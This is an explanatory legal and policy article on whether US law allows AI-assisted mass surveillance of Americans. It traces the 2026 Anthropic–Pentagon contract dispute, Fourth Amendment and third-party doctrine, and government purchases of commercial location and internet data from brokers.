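# Does US law permit AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans? The question raised by the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

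## The Anthropic ban and the legal terms behind the surveillance question

Mass domestic surveillance means collecting or analyzing information about large numbers of people in the United States without suspecting any of them individually. Whether US law lets the government do this with artificial intelligence became a public question in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) use its model, Claude, for such surveillance. Pentagon officials said that mass domestic surveillance was already illegal and that they had no interest in it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that where such surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

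Both can be right, because the two sides may have defined "surveillance" differently. Fortune, in *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), noted at the time that the dispute could come down to that difference. It would plainly be illegal for the government to listen in on every phone call in Ohio without warrants. The law is much less clear if the government buys the location history of every phone in Ohio from a data broker (a company that gathers personal data from apps, advertising systems and other sources and sells it) and has a model sort through it. Axios, in *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026), reported that few laws limit what the government can do with AI, so a use can be widely unpopular and still fully legal. Some limits do exist, though, and whether a use is legal depends on the kind of data, how an agency got it, whom it concerns and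 what the agency does with it afterwards.

### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

The fullest account of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the government. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to Klare's *AI Goes to War* (2026), Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards of the same size.

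Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that pick and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model.

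In the fall of 2025, the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Pentagon negotiators asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow its AI to be used "for all lawful uses", which officials also worded as "all lawful purposes" and "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

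In emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Amodei objected that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which could let him declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 26 Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused Hegseth's terms and pointed out that the threats contradict each other, since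 one treats the company as a danger and the other treats its product as indispensable. The same day the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, posted that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans "(which is illegal)" and repeated the deadline, as Zeale reported in *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with six months for the Pentagon and similar users to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letters were dated March 3, and Anthropic received them the next day. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion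 for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Congress wrote the underlying power for cases in which an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and no one had used it against an American company before. Yet the talks were still going on the morning of March 4, when Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the words "I think we are very close here".

The two letters relied on different statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, with different results. The district court said it was not deciding who should set the limits on Claude. Its orders are therefore a good record of the dispute but offer little guidance on whether the surveillance would be lawful.

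### What counts as a search

People who call government surveillance illegal usually have the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution in mind. The National Constitution Center's *Fourth Amendment* page has the full text, a single sentence that took effect in December 1791. The first half protects people and their homes, papers and belongings from "unreasonable searches and seizures". The second half limits warrants, the orders by which a judge authorizes officers to search or seize. A judge may issue a warrant only on "probable cause" supported by a sworn statement, and the warrant must specify "the place to be searched, and the persons or things to be seized".

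Probable cause requires much less than proof. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the US Supreme Court described it as a "fair probability" that evidence of a crime will be found in a particular place. Mass surveillance could still hardly ever meet that standard, because it starts without suspicion of anyone in particular. An officer seeking a warrant would have little to swear to and nothing specific to describe. If the government needed a warrant for every kind of data it gathers, the Pentagon's claim that mass surveillance is illegal would be close to correct under any definition of the term.

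The government does not need a warrant for every kind of surveillance. Whether it needs one depends largely on what counts as a "search". Courts first ask whether officials conducted a search or a seizure. If they did, it must be reasonable. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that this ordinarily means they needed a warrant, with some exceptions. If they did not conduct a search or a seizure, the Fourth Amendment does not require a judge's approval, suspicion or a record of why they wanted the information, though a statute may.

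Courts once tied the definition of a search to property. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that wiretapping was not a search if agents did not trespass. The US Supreme Court (1967) abandoned that view in *Katz v. United States*. FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded Charles Katz passing on betting information. A lower court had found no Fourth Amendment violation because the agents had not entered the booth. Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the majority that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". He reasoned that although Katz was visible through the glass, he had shut out "the uninvited ear" and was entitled to rely on the privacy of his call.

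Later courts took their test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion in the case. The person must actually have expected privacy, and society must accept that expectation as reasonable. A physical intrusion can still count as a search too. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that police had carried out a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car. The Congressional Research Service's *Geofence and Keyword Searches* (2026) presents that ruling alongside the privacy test.

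### Records in a company's hands

But Stewart also wrote in *Katz* that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public". In the 1970s, the Court built on this in two cases about records that companies held. Those cases produced the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else.

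The first was the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (1976). Treasury agents investigating an illegal distillery in Georgia subpoenaed two banks for Mitch Miller's account records. A subpoena is a demand for documents that, unlike a search warrant, needs no judge's approval in advance. The banks handed over copies of his checks and deposit slips without telling him. Miller argued that he had shared these papers with the banks for a limited purpose. The Court replied that they were the banks' business records, and that a depositor "takes the risk" that the bank will pass on what it knows, even if he trusted the bank to keep it private.

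The US Supreme Court decided *Smith v. Maryland* three years later, in 1979. A man who had robbed a woman in Baltimore kept telephoning her. Police suspected Michael Lee Smith. Without a warrant or court order, they had the phone company install a pen register, a device that logs the numbers dialed from a line. The log showed a call from Smith's home to the victim. The Court held that using the pen register was not a search, because everyone who dials a number knows they are giving it to the phone company.

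The Court distinguished *Katz* because a pen register records only the numbers someone dialed, not what anyone said. The usual terms now are content, for the substance of a communication, and metadata, for the facts around it, such as who contacted whom and when. Content gets strong constitutional protection, but after *Smith*, metadata held by a company generally got none.

Two of the dissents in *Smith* raised objections that seem to apply to modern data as well. Stewart, who had written the majority opinion in *Katz*, objected that a list of the numbers a person calls could reveal the most intimate details of their life. Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected the idea that telephone users "assume" a risk, because a person who needs a telephone has no realistic way to decline it. His argument is stronger now that an ordinary day of phone use leaves records with dozens of companies.

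The two cases that established the third-party doctrine each concerned one suspect and a narrow set of records. Neither tested the doctrine on bulk collection, though it is often the starting point for arguing that such collection is constitutional. In a footnote in *Miller*, the Court remarked that it was not dealing with a wide-ranging inquiry into people's intimate affairs conducted at the unreviewed discretion of the executive. In *Carpenter* (2018) and *Chatrie* (June 2026), the Court narrowed the doctrine for phone location records that the government compels a company to disclose. Just Security reports that agencies maintain these rulings do not apply to data they buy.

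The term "US person" comes from surveillance statutes and agency rules rather than the Constitution. It chiefly means a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, wherever they are, so it includes a citizen living in Paris but not a French tourist in Chicago. Many protections in foreign-intelligence law apply to US persons, but a promise not to spy on "Americans" could refer either to them or to people in the United States.

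### Acquiring, keeping and analyzing

Suppose an agency buys a year of phone location records for Denver. It acquires the data on the day of the purchase, keeps it for as long as the files stay on its servers, and analyzes it when an official asks a model to list every phone that spent Friday afternoons at a certain mosque and also appeared at a certain protest. The law treats these as three separate acts, and a rule that governs one may not apply to the others, even though the people on the list would probably regard them all as one act of surveillance.

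Fourth Amendment cases have mostly been about acquiring. *Katz*, *Miller* and *Smith* all turned on how the government came by its information. *Miller* also shows the Court separating that step from keeping. A 1970 law required banks to maintain records of their customers' transactions, and the Court had already held that the record-keeping alone invaded no depositor's rights. Whether the government could then obtain the records was a further question. (The bank was the one keeping them, so the case does not settle how long an agency may hold on to data of its own.)

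License plate readers, cameras that log passing cars, are a more recent example. According to the Congressional Research Service, court challenges have targeted both the collection of plate data and police searches of the resulting databases. Federal courts have generally rejected both kinds of challenge, but some judges have wondered in their opinions whether linking many images together, or adding AI, would change the result. None has said at what point it would, and there is still very little case law on AI surveillance.

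Anthropic's restriction mattered most at the analysis stage, because the company sells a model that can read location records, not the records themselves. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes the company as seeking to stop Claude from spying on Americans, particularly through the analysis of such records. In his statement, Amodei said the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that powerful AI can assemble these "individually innocuous" pieces into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale. If legal limits apply only when data is acquired, they do not restrict what the government does with data it has lawfully bought. Acquisition and analysis can be hard to separate in practice, since a model with search tools can fetch more data during an analysis, which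 was part of Anthropic's worry about reliability.

### Lawful because no rule forbids it

The word "lawful" in the Pentagon's clause covers practices that a court has upheld or that Congress has expressly authorized. It can also cover a practice that no court has approved, if the practice falls within an agency's general powers and no rule forbids it.

Buying data has rested largely on that last basis. In a January 2021 memo quoted by Criminal Legal News, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that it "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" when it buys or uses commercially available data for intelligence. This was the agency's own reading of a Supreme Court case, and no judge had approved it. According to an article in Lawfare, government attorneys have mostly concluded that buying data is a valid way around the constitutional limits that would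 apply if agencies collected it directly.

Such a reading can go untested in court for years. Miller could fight the subpoenas because he faced criminal charges, and before his trial he asked the court to exclude the bank records. People whose location history is in a purchased file usually never learn of the purchase, so they cannot sue over it. Under an "all lawful purposes" clause, the Pentagon could in practice have used Claude for whatever its own lawyers believed the law allowed, until a court or Congress told them otherwise.

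## What the Pentagon asked for, and who called it legal

The talks broke down over data that the government can buy. *How Talks Between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. Fell Apart*, by Frenkel, Metz and Barnes, appeared in The New York Times two days after the ban. It reported that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude to collect and analyze unclassified commercial data on Americans in bulk, including location and web browsing records. Anyone can buy such data, which officials call commercially available information. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to make a legally binding promise not to use Claude on it.

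People on both sides told the reporters that they still disagreed over only a few words on surveillance. Those words would determine whether the Pentagon could use Claude on the kind of data that its Defense Intelligence Agency believed it could buy without a warrant.

### The last day of talks

The Atlantic reported that on the morning of Friday, February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic learned that his team was willing to remove phrases such as "as appropriate" from the Pentagon's commitments. In earlier drafts, those phrases had left the commitments with little force, because the Pentagon would decide what was appropriate. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* compares The Atlantic's reporting with the Times account.

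By the afternoon it was clear that the concession did not cover bulk data. Michael was on a call with Anthropic executives when Trump posted his order, and the call continued. People briefed on the negotiations told Frenkel and colleagues that Michael made the request for commercial data during this call.

Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's eavesdropping agency, use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) if the Pentagon promised not to use Claude on the commercial data. Michael asked to speak to Amodei. The executives replied that Amodei was in a meeting and needed more time. Shortly afterwards Hegseth said the talks were over, and at 5:14 p.m. he announced the supply-chain-risk designation.

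Anthropic's FISA offer allowed Claude to work with some information about Americans. The NSA mostly targets foreigners abroad, but it also picks up the calls and emails of Americans who are in touch with them, which lawyers call incidental collection. Anthropic was prepared to let Claude analyze that material, which can include what people said, but not records about Americans that any company can buy.

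A likely reason is that Congress wrote rules for FISA material and set up a special court to oversee the program, while purchased data has far fewer controls. The offer also fits Amodei's statement the day before, which supported using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". On this reading, Anthropic cared less about whether the data included Americans than about whether anyone outside the agency had a say in how the agency used it.

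### How good the evidence is

Most of what the public knows about the request comes from unnamed sources. The Times interviewed a dozen people from several companies and government agencies, so its account is unlikely to be only Anthropic's version. But the Times attributes the bulk-data request to "people briefed on the negotiations", which could include people who heard about the call secondhand. The article gives no separate source for the FISA offer.

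The Atlantic described the data differently. In passages quoted in Briefly's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon*, the magazine listed the questions people ask chatbots, their Google searches, their GPS-tracked movements and their credit card transactions, all of which an analyst could cross-reference. These passages name no source either, and they say the bulk data "could include" such things, so the list is probably the magazine's illustration rather than something Michael read out. Location is the only specific type of data that clearly appears in both accounts, though search history overlaps with web browsing.

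Another difference, more important legally, is that the Atlantic wrote of analyzing bulk data, while the Times wrote of both collecting and analyzing it. If the Pentagon wanted Claude only for analysis, it could have used data that it or another agency already had, without buying more.

The Financial Times reported that defense officials demanded that Anthropic remove contract language limiting the "analysis of bulk acquired data", according to Circlo, a news site that relayed the report. In the Times version, the Pentagon asked for a permission rather than the removal of a prohibition. Under an "all lawful purposes" clause, the two requests have much the same effect, because once the prohibition is gone, the contract allows lawful analysis of bulk data without having to mention it.

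The best confirmation that bulk collection was in dispute comes from Michael himself, who said on a podcast that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk collect public information on people" using its AI system. He presumably meant using the system to collect the information, not collecting it on the system's users. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes the remark. The magazine is partisan, but these are his words on the record. Nothing in the remark, or in the Times or Atlantic accounts, shows that the Pentagon had a particular program in mind.

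Agreement on bulk data might not have saved the deal. Frenkel and colleagues attribute much of the failure to frustration between men who did not like one another. Michael also had an alternative, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called him on February 25, and within a day the two had a rough framework for a contract.

Michael told Pirate Wires, a technology publication, that Anthropic leaked details of the talks to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who dislike Trump. He found it suspicious that, of everything the two sides had discussed, only autonomous weapons and "this mass surveillance stuff" had leaked. He may be right about the motive, but his podcast remark makes it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the disagreement.

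### Amodei, Michael and Altman on the law

Amodei said that "to the extent that" mass domestic surveillance is legal, the reason is that the law has not caught up with AI. This claim is narrower than many summaries of it, because he did not say that such surveillance is legal. He added that the intelligence agencies had acknowledged that buying Americans' records raises privacy concerns, and that members of both parties in Congress opposed the practice.

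He later told CBS News that the courts' reading of the Fourth Amendment and the laws passed by Congress had both fallen behind. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (Nazzaro, 2026) quotes him calling the problem "Congress's job". Anthropic's restriction was therefore meant to fill a gap until lawmakers acted.

Michael repeatedly objected that nobody elected Anthropic to fill that gap. In February he told reporters that the country already had "a robust set of laws about surveillance" that had gone through the democratic process, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Klare also quotes him as saying, "We won't have any BigTech company decide Americans' civil liberties."

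This argument about who should decide is serious, and some people with no stake in Anthropic's contract partly agree with it. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that a democracy is in a bad position if either the Pentagon or a company writes these rules. But the argument does not establish what the law currently forbids.

CBS News asked Michael why the Pentagon would not put a ban on mass surveillance of Americans in writing. He answered that the law and Pentagon policies already barred it. He said the Pentagon would "put it in writing that we're specifically acknowledging" the federal laws that restrict the military from surveilling Americans. He added, "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing."

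Acknowledging a law is a weaker commitment than promising not to do something. Suppose the contract had contained Michael's acknowledgment, and the Pentagon had then bought a file of phone locations and asked Claude to pick out everyone who attended a protest. If the laws he was acknowledging do not cover purchased data, the Pentagon would have broken neither the law nor the contract. Under Anthropic's wording, it would have broken the contract even if the law allowed the search. The policies Michael mentioned are an even weaker guarantee, because the Pentagon can rewrite them.

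Amodei seems to have viewed the offer this way. He told CBS that the Pentagon had not "in any way agreed to our exceptions in any meaningful way", according to The Singju Post's transcript of the interview. He pointed out that Parnell had restated the "all lawful use" position only the day before the deadline.

Michael also argued that the Pentagon was the wrong agency to worry about. He told Pirate Wires that it is "not the FBI" or the Department of Homeland Security, and that "the notion that we would get painted as wanting to do that is crazy". He has a point, since those agencies do most federal policing inside the country. But the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency are both part of the Pentagon, and in 2013 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was secretly collecting the phone records of millions of Americans.

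Some outside experts also doubted that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Nazzaro that it "seems unlikely", given the restrictions in US law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, told Axios that the dispute was "about personalities and politics much more than real policy disagreements". Both judgments are mainly about what the Pentagon would probably do, whereas the clause it wanted would have governed what it was allowed to do, including under later officials.

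If the Pentagon had no such plans and the law already forbade them, a sentence ruling them out would not have restricted it further, so its refusal to accept one needs another explanation. The Decoder reports that Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks Anthropic's demands largely matched existing US law and that the Pentagon forced the confrontation partly to show strength, since giving way would have set a precedent for talks with other companies.

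That is plausible for the general ban on mass surveillance. It is less plausible for bulk commercial data, where the two sides were arguing over a specific use that existing law may not forbid. Michael's podcast remark also suggests that he saw the limit on bulk collection as a real constraint.

Altman's position falls between the other two. According to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), he told the Pentagon that OpenAI, like Anthropic, did not want its technology used for mass surveillance of Americans, and he urged officials not to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. But he accepted use for "all lawful purposes" in exchange for the right to build technical guardrails into OpenAI's systems.

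He announced the deal on X that Friday night, writing that a ban on domestic mass surveillance was one of OpenAI's most important safety principles. He said the Pentagon agreed with this principle and "reflects" it "in law and policy" (The Intercept, 2026).

"Reflects" is a vague word for a legal limit. FISA and the Fourth Amendment both reflect a principle against mass surveillance in that they restrict some forms of it, but possibly neither stops an agency from buying location records. Axios reported that weekend that OpenAI's deal did not explicitly prohibit such purchases either.

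Within days, after a public backlash, Altman announced an amended agreement that explicitly prohibited intentional domestic surveillance. If existing law had clearly settled the matter, OpenAI could more easily have pointed to the law, though it may have added the prohibition only to reassure people.

### What Dean and Vance actually said

Jeff Dean's support for Anthropic's limits is easy to misread as support for the company's view of the law. Dean, the chief scientist at Google DeepMind, backed the limits in a post on X on February 25, according to AIDIRECTORY's *Google DeepMind scientist backs Anthropic limits in Pentagon dispute* (2026). Hegseth had issued his ultimatum the day before. Google held its own Pentagon AI award, so Dean was backing a competitor against one of his employer's customers.

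Google AI scientist Jeff Dean endorsed a comment by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard. Telecomlive's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed with what Anthropic* quotes Barak as writing that "the last thing I want is government using AI for mass surveillance of Americans". Dean added that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment and chills free expression, and that surveillance systems are prone to misuse.

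Dean turned Barak's wish into a conclusion about the Constitution. That conclusion is too broad because it does not distinguish data the government buys from data it compels a company to hand over. The law would strongly support Dean if the government recorded everyone's phone calls without warrants. The Supreme Court's recent rulings on location records would also give him considerable support if the government forced phone companies to disclose everyone's movements. But if an agency buys records of those movements from a broker, the government's lawyers say the Fourth Amendment does not apply, and Dean's post offers no argument against that position.

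His other two points are stronger, since neither depends on how an agency got its data. Someone who stays away from a protest for fear of ending up on a list will stay away whether the government bought the list or subpoenaed it. An official can misuse the list in either case. These are good reasons to want a law against the practice, but they do not show that one exists.

Barak, who has ties to OpenAI, was more specific in a March 3 post on his blog Windows on Theory, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). The post referred to OpenAI's Pentagon agreement as "our deal" and welcomed an explicit understanding that the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's models for domestic mass surveillance, "including via analysis of commercially available information", the category missing from Dean's post.

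Vice President JD Vance's earlier remark was about something else. He told Martha MacCallum of Fox News, "I worry about companies using artificial intelligence to surveil Americans." MEAWW's *'The worst': JD Vance takes aim at Fox News polling* (2026) reported the interview on February 18, nine days before the ban. Market Realist's *JD Vance is worried about companies quietly using AI to monitor Americans* (2026) includes the same quote and credits Reuters.

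Vance went on to say that he worried about invasions of privacy and political bias, citing Google's search results in 2020 and 2021 as his example. His reported remarks did not mention the Pentagon, Anthropic or government surveillance, so they don't show that he dissented from the administration or thought government surveillance was illegal.

Vance's worry about companies collecting data is connected to Amodei's worry about what happens after the government buys it. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a company that tracks its customers does not violate it. But brokers sell the records that companies gather to government agencies.

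In June, Vance said that the possible use of AI for mass surveillance of the population frightened him, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). His remark is broad enough to include surveillance by governments, but he made it almost four months after the ban, and it doesn't address what the law allows.

### Surveillance in ordinary speech and in law

In early March, reporters began asking lawyers the question the negotiators had argued over. Michelle Kim reported in MIT Technology Review on March 6 that Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, believes much of what people ordinarily call surveillance does not legally count as surveillance.

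Suppose an official reads a woman's public posts, looks up her voter registration and buys a record of where her phone has been. Most people would call this surveillance. But a court would probably find no Fourth Amendment search in the first two steps, and the Supreme Court has never held that the third is one. If none of the steps is a search, it is hard to say when the official needed a warrant.

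If Rozenshtein is right, Parnell's statement that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal could be accurate and still give them little protection, because the legal meaning of surveillance would leave out much of what the public had in mind. On March 2, Fortune reported a similar concern from some legal and policy experts, who pointed to a possible gap in the law on large-scale analysis of Americans' data.

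His argument describes current law, but courts can change what counts as a search, as the Supreme Court did in *Katz*. An activity that is not a search under the Fourth Amendment may also still break a statute or an agency rule. FISA has its own definition of "electronic surveillance", and agencies have internal rules on information about US persons.

The government had already put a similar view in writing, according to Bang and Gallagher's Bloomberg article *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*. They cited a 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It found that agencies treated data from brokers as "publicly available information", which meant they could acquire and analyze it without a warrant. Bang and Gallagher also reported that US agencies, including the Pentagon, had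 bought browsing and location data from brokers.

This helps clarify Michael's podcast remark that Anthropic objected to bulk collection of "public information". Intelligence agencies also use that phrase for a purchased history of where someone's phone has been, though many listeners would have thought of newspapers or open social media accounts. Amodei similarly wrote that the government could buy Americans' records "from public sources", though hardly anyone has seen their own file or knows who is selling it.

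The same 2022 report, from the intelligence agencies' own overseer, recorded the belief that no warrant was necessary. It also gave reasons a person might want one, warning that commercial data can reveal intimate details of people's private behavior and social connections, and that someone could misuse it "to pry into private lives".

Bang and Gallagher also asked researchers what language models add to this. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University said the models can infer traits that the data doesn't state, such as personality and likely political orientation. Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said location data can show that someone has been talking to a lawyer or a reporter. In her view, agencies could not carry out surveillance on this scale without AI.

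Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists told Nazzaro that the practical limit on surveillance has shifted from how much data an agency can collect to how much it can analyze. When people had to read the records, an agency could buy data on millions of Americans but look closely at only a few of them. The 2022 report's "publicly available" label applied to all the records, including those no analyst had time to read.

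## How agencies buy Americans' location and browsing data

Commercial location data, which Michael wanted Claude to analyze, usually comes from ordinary phone apps. Suppose a woman in Tulsa opens a free weather app that she has allowed to use her location for the local forecast. Her phone gives the app her position, often to within a few yards, along with the time and the phone's advertising identifier. The identifier is a string of letters and numbers that lets advertisers recognize the same phone in different apps. It does not contain her name, and she could reset it or turn it off if she knew it was there.

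Her record can leave the app in two ways. A data company may pay the developer to include code that sends her location straight to the company. The app may also share her location when it auctions ad space, which takes a fraction of a second. The offer sent to bidders often includes the phone's identifier and location, so that they can judge how much showing her an ad is worth. The losing bidders also see this information, and a company can join the auctions mainly to collect it.

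Senator Ron Wyden (2024), an Oregon Democrat who has investigated data brokers for years, described the rest of the route in a letter to the director of national intelligence. App developers sell the records to brokers, who resell them to defense contractors, who resell them to the government. The chain can include other companies. Ankney's *Data Mining* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation of Near Intelligence, which claimed to have data on more than a billion phones and other devices. Near bought the data from brokers who usually supplied advertisers and sold it to contractors working for military and intelligence agencies. Once her record has been resold this way, the woman in Tulsa has no practical way to find out who has it, and the app's developer may not know either.

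The agency may buy a copy of the data or a subscription that lets it search the seller's database. With a typical subscription, an official draws a line around a building on a map, picks a time and gets a list of the phones that were there. The official can then choose one phone and see where else it has been, including in the months before anyone was interested in its owner.

This market exists partly because the United States has no comprehensive data privacy statute and most states do little to limit the collection of consumer data, as Tokson (2023) explained in *When the Government Buys Sensitive Personal Data*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal privacy regulator, has taken some action, including a January 2024 case against X-Mode Social, a broker that had sold data from phones in the United States to military customers through contractors.

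According to Wyden, the FTC's position was that brokers must get people's informed consent before selling such data, and must tell them it could go to "government contractors for national security purposes". He knew of no company that gave this warning, and concluded that the whole industry was probably breaking the law. But an FTC order against one broker does not bind the others, so the government could keep buying from them unless someone enforced the same standard against them too.

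### How a record without a name identifies someone

Companies often call location data anonymous because it comes without names. But the Tulsa phone spends most nights at one address and most working days at another. Property records may show who owns the house, and the employer's website may list its staff. Very few people will appear in both places. Philippe Golle and Kurt Partridge tested this idea on US census data in 2009. They found that for at least half of American workers, no one else both lived in the same census block and worked in the same census block. (In a city, a census block is often just a city block.)

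Once someone has matched the phone to a name, that name is attached to every other place in its history, such as a clinic or a church. In a 2022 report for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), outside advisers acknowledged that it is often possible to identify people in "anonymized" data by combining it with other data for sale.

Some intelligence agencies nevertheless did not treat such data as sensitive, reasoning that they had no second dataset to match it against or did not intend to identify anyone. The advisers called this "unacceptably narrow", according to Baumohl's (2023) analysis for the privacy group EPIC, *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*. They were right, because an agency can later change its intentions or buy a second dataset. The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office, for example, bought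 access to Thomson Reuters CLEAR, a database with billions of pieces of information, partly to "resolve identities".

### Purchases by the Pentagon and its agencies

In November 2020, Vice's technology site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to Locate X, a phone-location tool sold by the contractor Babel Street. The command confirmed the purchase and said it used the tool to support missions overseas. The article also reported that Muslim Pro, a prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, was sending its users' locations to X-Mode, which sold data to military contractors.

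Motherboard described two separate supply chains and did not show that data from the prayer app Muslim Pro reached Special Operations Command, though retellings often combine the two findings and say the command bought it. The article did show that data about people who used an app to check prayer times could end up in a dataset marketed to the military. After it appeared, Muslim Pro said it would stop sharing data with X-Mode.

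The Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases are better documented because the agency described them in a paper it sent Congress in January 2021. The agency said it was paying for another agency to buy smartphone location data, and that it believed it needed no warrant. The data arrived without labels showing which phones were in the United States, so the agency had to separate the American records afterwards. It could keep those records and, with internal approval, search them. The agency said staff had received that approval five times in two and a half years.

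Each of the five searches could have covered many phones, and the agency itself decided whether to grant permission. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Wyden asked the agency's director, Lieutenant General James Adams, about its current purchases. Biometric Update reported that Adams would not answer yes or no and said that everything the agency bought went through legal channels.

The military also buys records of internet traffic. These usually show which internet addresses exchanged data, when, and how much, but not the content. They are less detailed than a browser history, but they can often reveal which website or service someone used. Wyden pointed out that they could show a person contacting a suicide hotline or a provider that mails abortion pills.

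In September 2022, Motherboard reported that the Navy, the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had together paid at least $3.5 million for Augury, a tool for searching internet traffic data. In a December 2023 letter that Wyden later released, the NSA acknowledged that it also buys internet traffic records, including records of communications entirely within the United States and of those with a foreign address at one end. It said it did not buy location data from phones known to be in the country.

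Wyden needed nearly three years to make the NSA's purchases public. The Pentagon told him about them in March 2021, then refused the request he made that May to release the unclassified information. It agreed only after he blocked the confirmation of a new NSA director. The Pentagon's top intelligence official also acknowledged in writing that its agencies had bought commercial data that included locations from US phones.

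The Intercept (2025) reported in May that ODNI planned a single portal through which intelligence agencies could get commercial data, including locations collected through advertising. Under the older arrangement, an agency generally had to buy a dataset itself or find another agency that already had it. A shared portal could reduce duplicate spending, but it would also make it easier for more agencies to search the same Americans' records.

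### Purchases by the FBI, the IRS and immigration agencies

FBI Director Christopher Wray told the Senate in March 2023 that the bureau had once bought location data derived from internet advertising, for a national security pilot project that was no longer active. At the March 2026 hearing, Wyden asked Wray's successor, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel said the FBI "uses all tools", according to FedScoop (2026).

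Patel added that the bureau's purchases of information are consistent with the Constitution and federal law, and that "it has led to some valuable intelligence for us" (Uren, 2026). Wyden had asked about phone locations, though Patel did not say outright that the purchases included them. His answer confirms that the FBI still buys commercial data and strongly suggests that it buys location data, but does not indicate how much.

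The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) made a smaller purchase. In June 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that the agency's criminal investigators had subscribed to a location database from the broker Venntel in 2017 and 2018. They let the subscription lapse after failing to find any of the people they were looking for.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), both part of the Department of Homeland Security, were also Venntel customers. In July 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union published records it had obtained by suing the department. The portion of the data that the department released contained about 336,000 location points from phones across North America. In September 2023 the department's inspector general found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had all used such data without first completing legally required privacy reviews. By early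 2024 both CBP and ICE had said they were stopping.

The department soon returned to the market. On March 3, 2026, Wyden and 70 other members of Congress asked the inspector general to investigate the department's purchases of Webloc, a Penlink tool that takes people's locations from advertising systems. The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* lists other kinds of data for sale to federal agents, including medical bills, insurance claims and airline passengers' flight details. An agency that stops buying one kind of data can therefore still learn a good deal about where someone goes and why.

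The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) also bought Webloc, and, unusually, the public knows how often it used the tool. Senator Ron Wyden's office reported 341 searches in *Wyden, Cloud Secure Major Privacy Victory* (2026): 222 tied to active case numbers, 64 related to violent crime, and 55 for training or demonstrations. The ATF told Congress on June 18, 2026, that it was canceling the contract, and promised to check whether its other vendors relied on advertising data.

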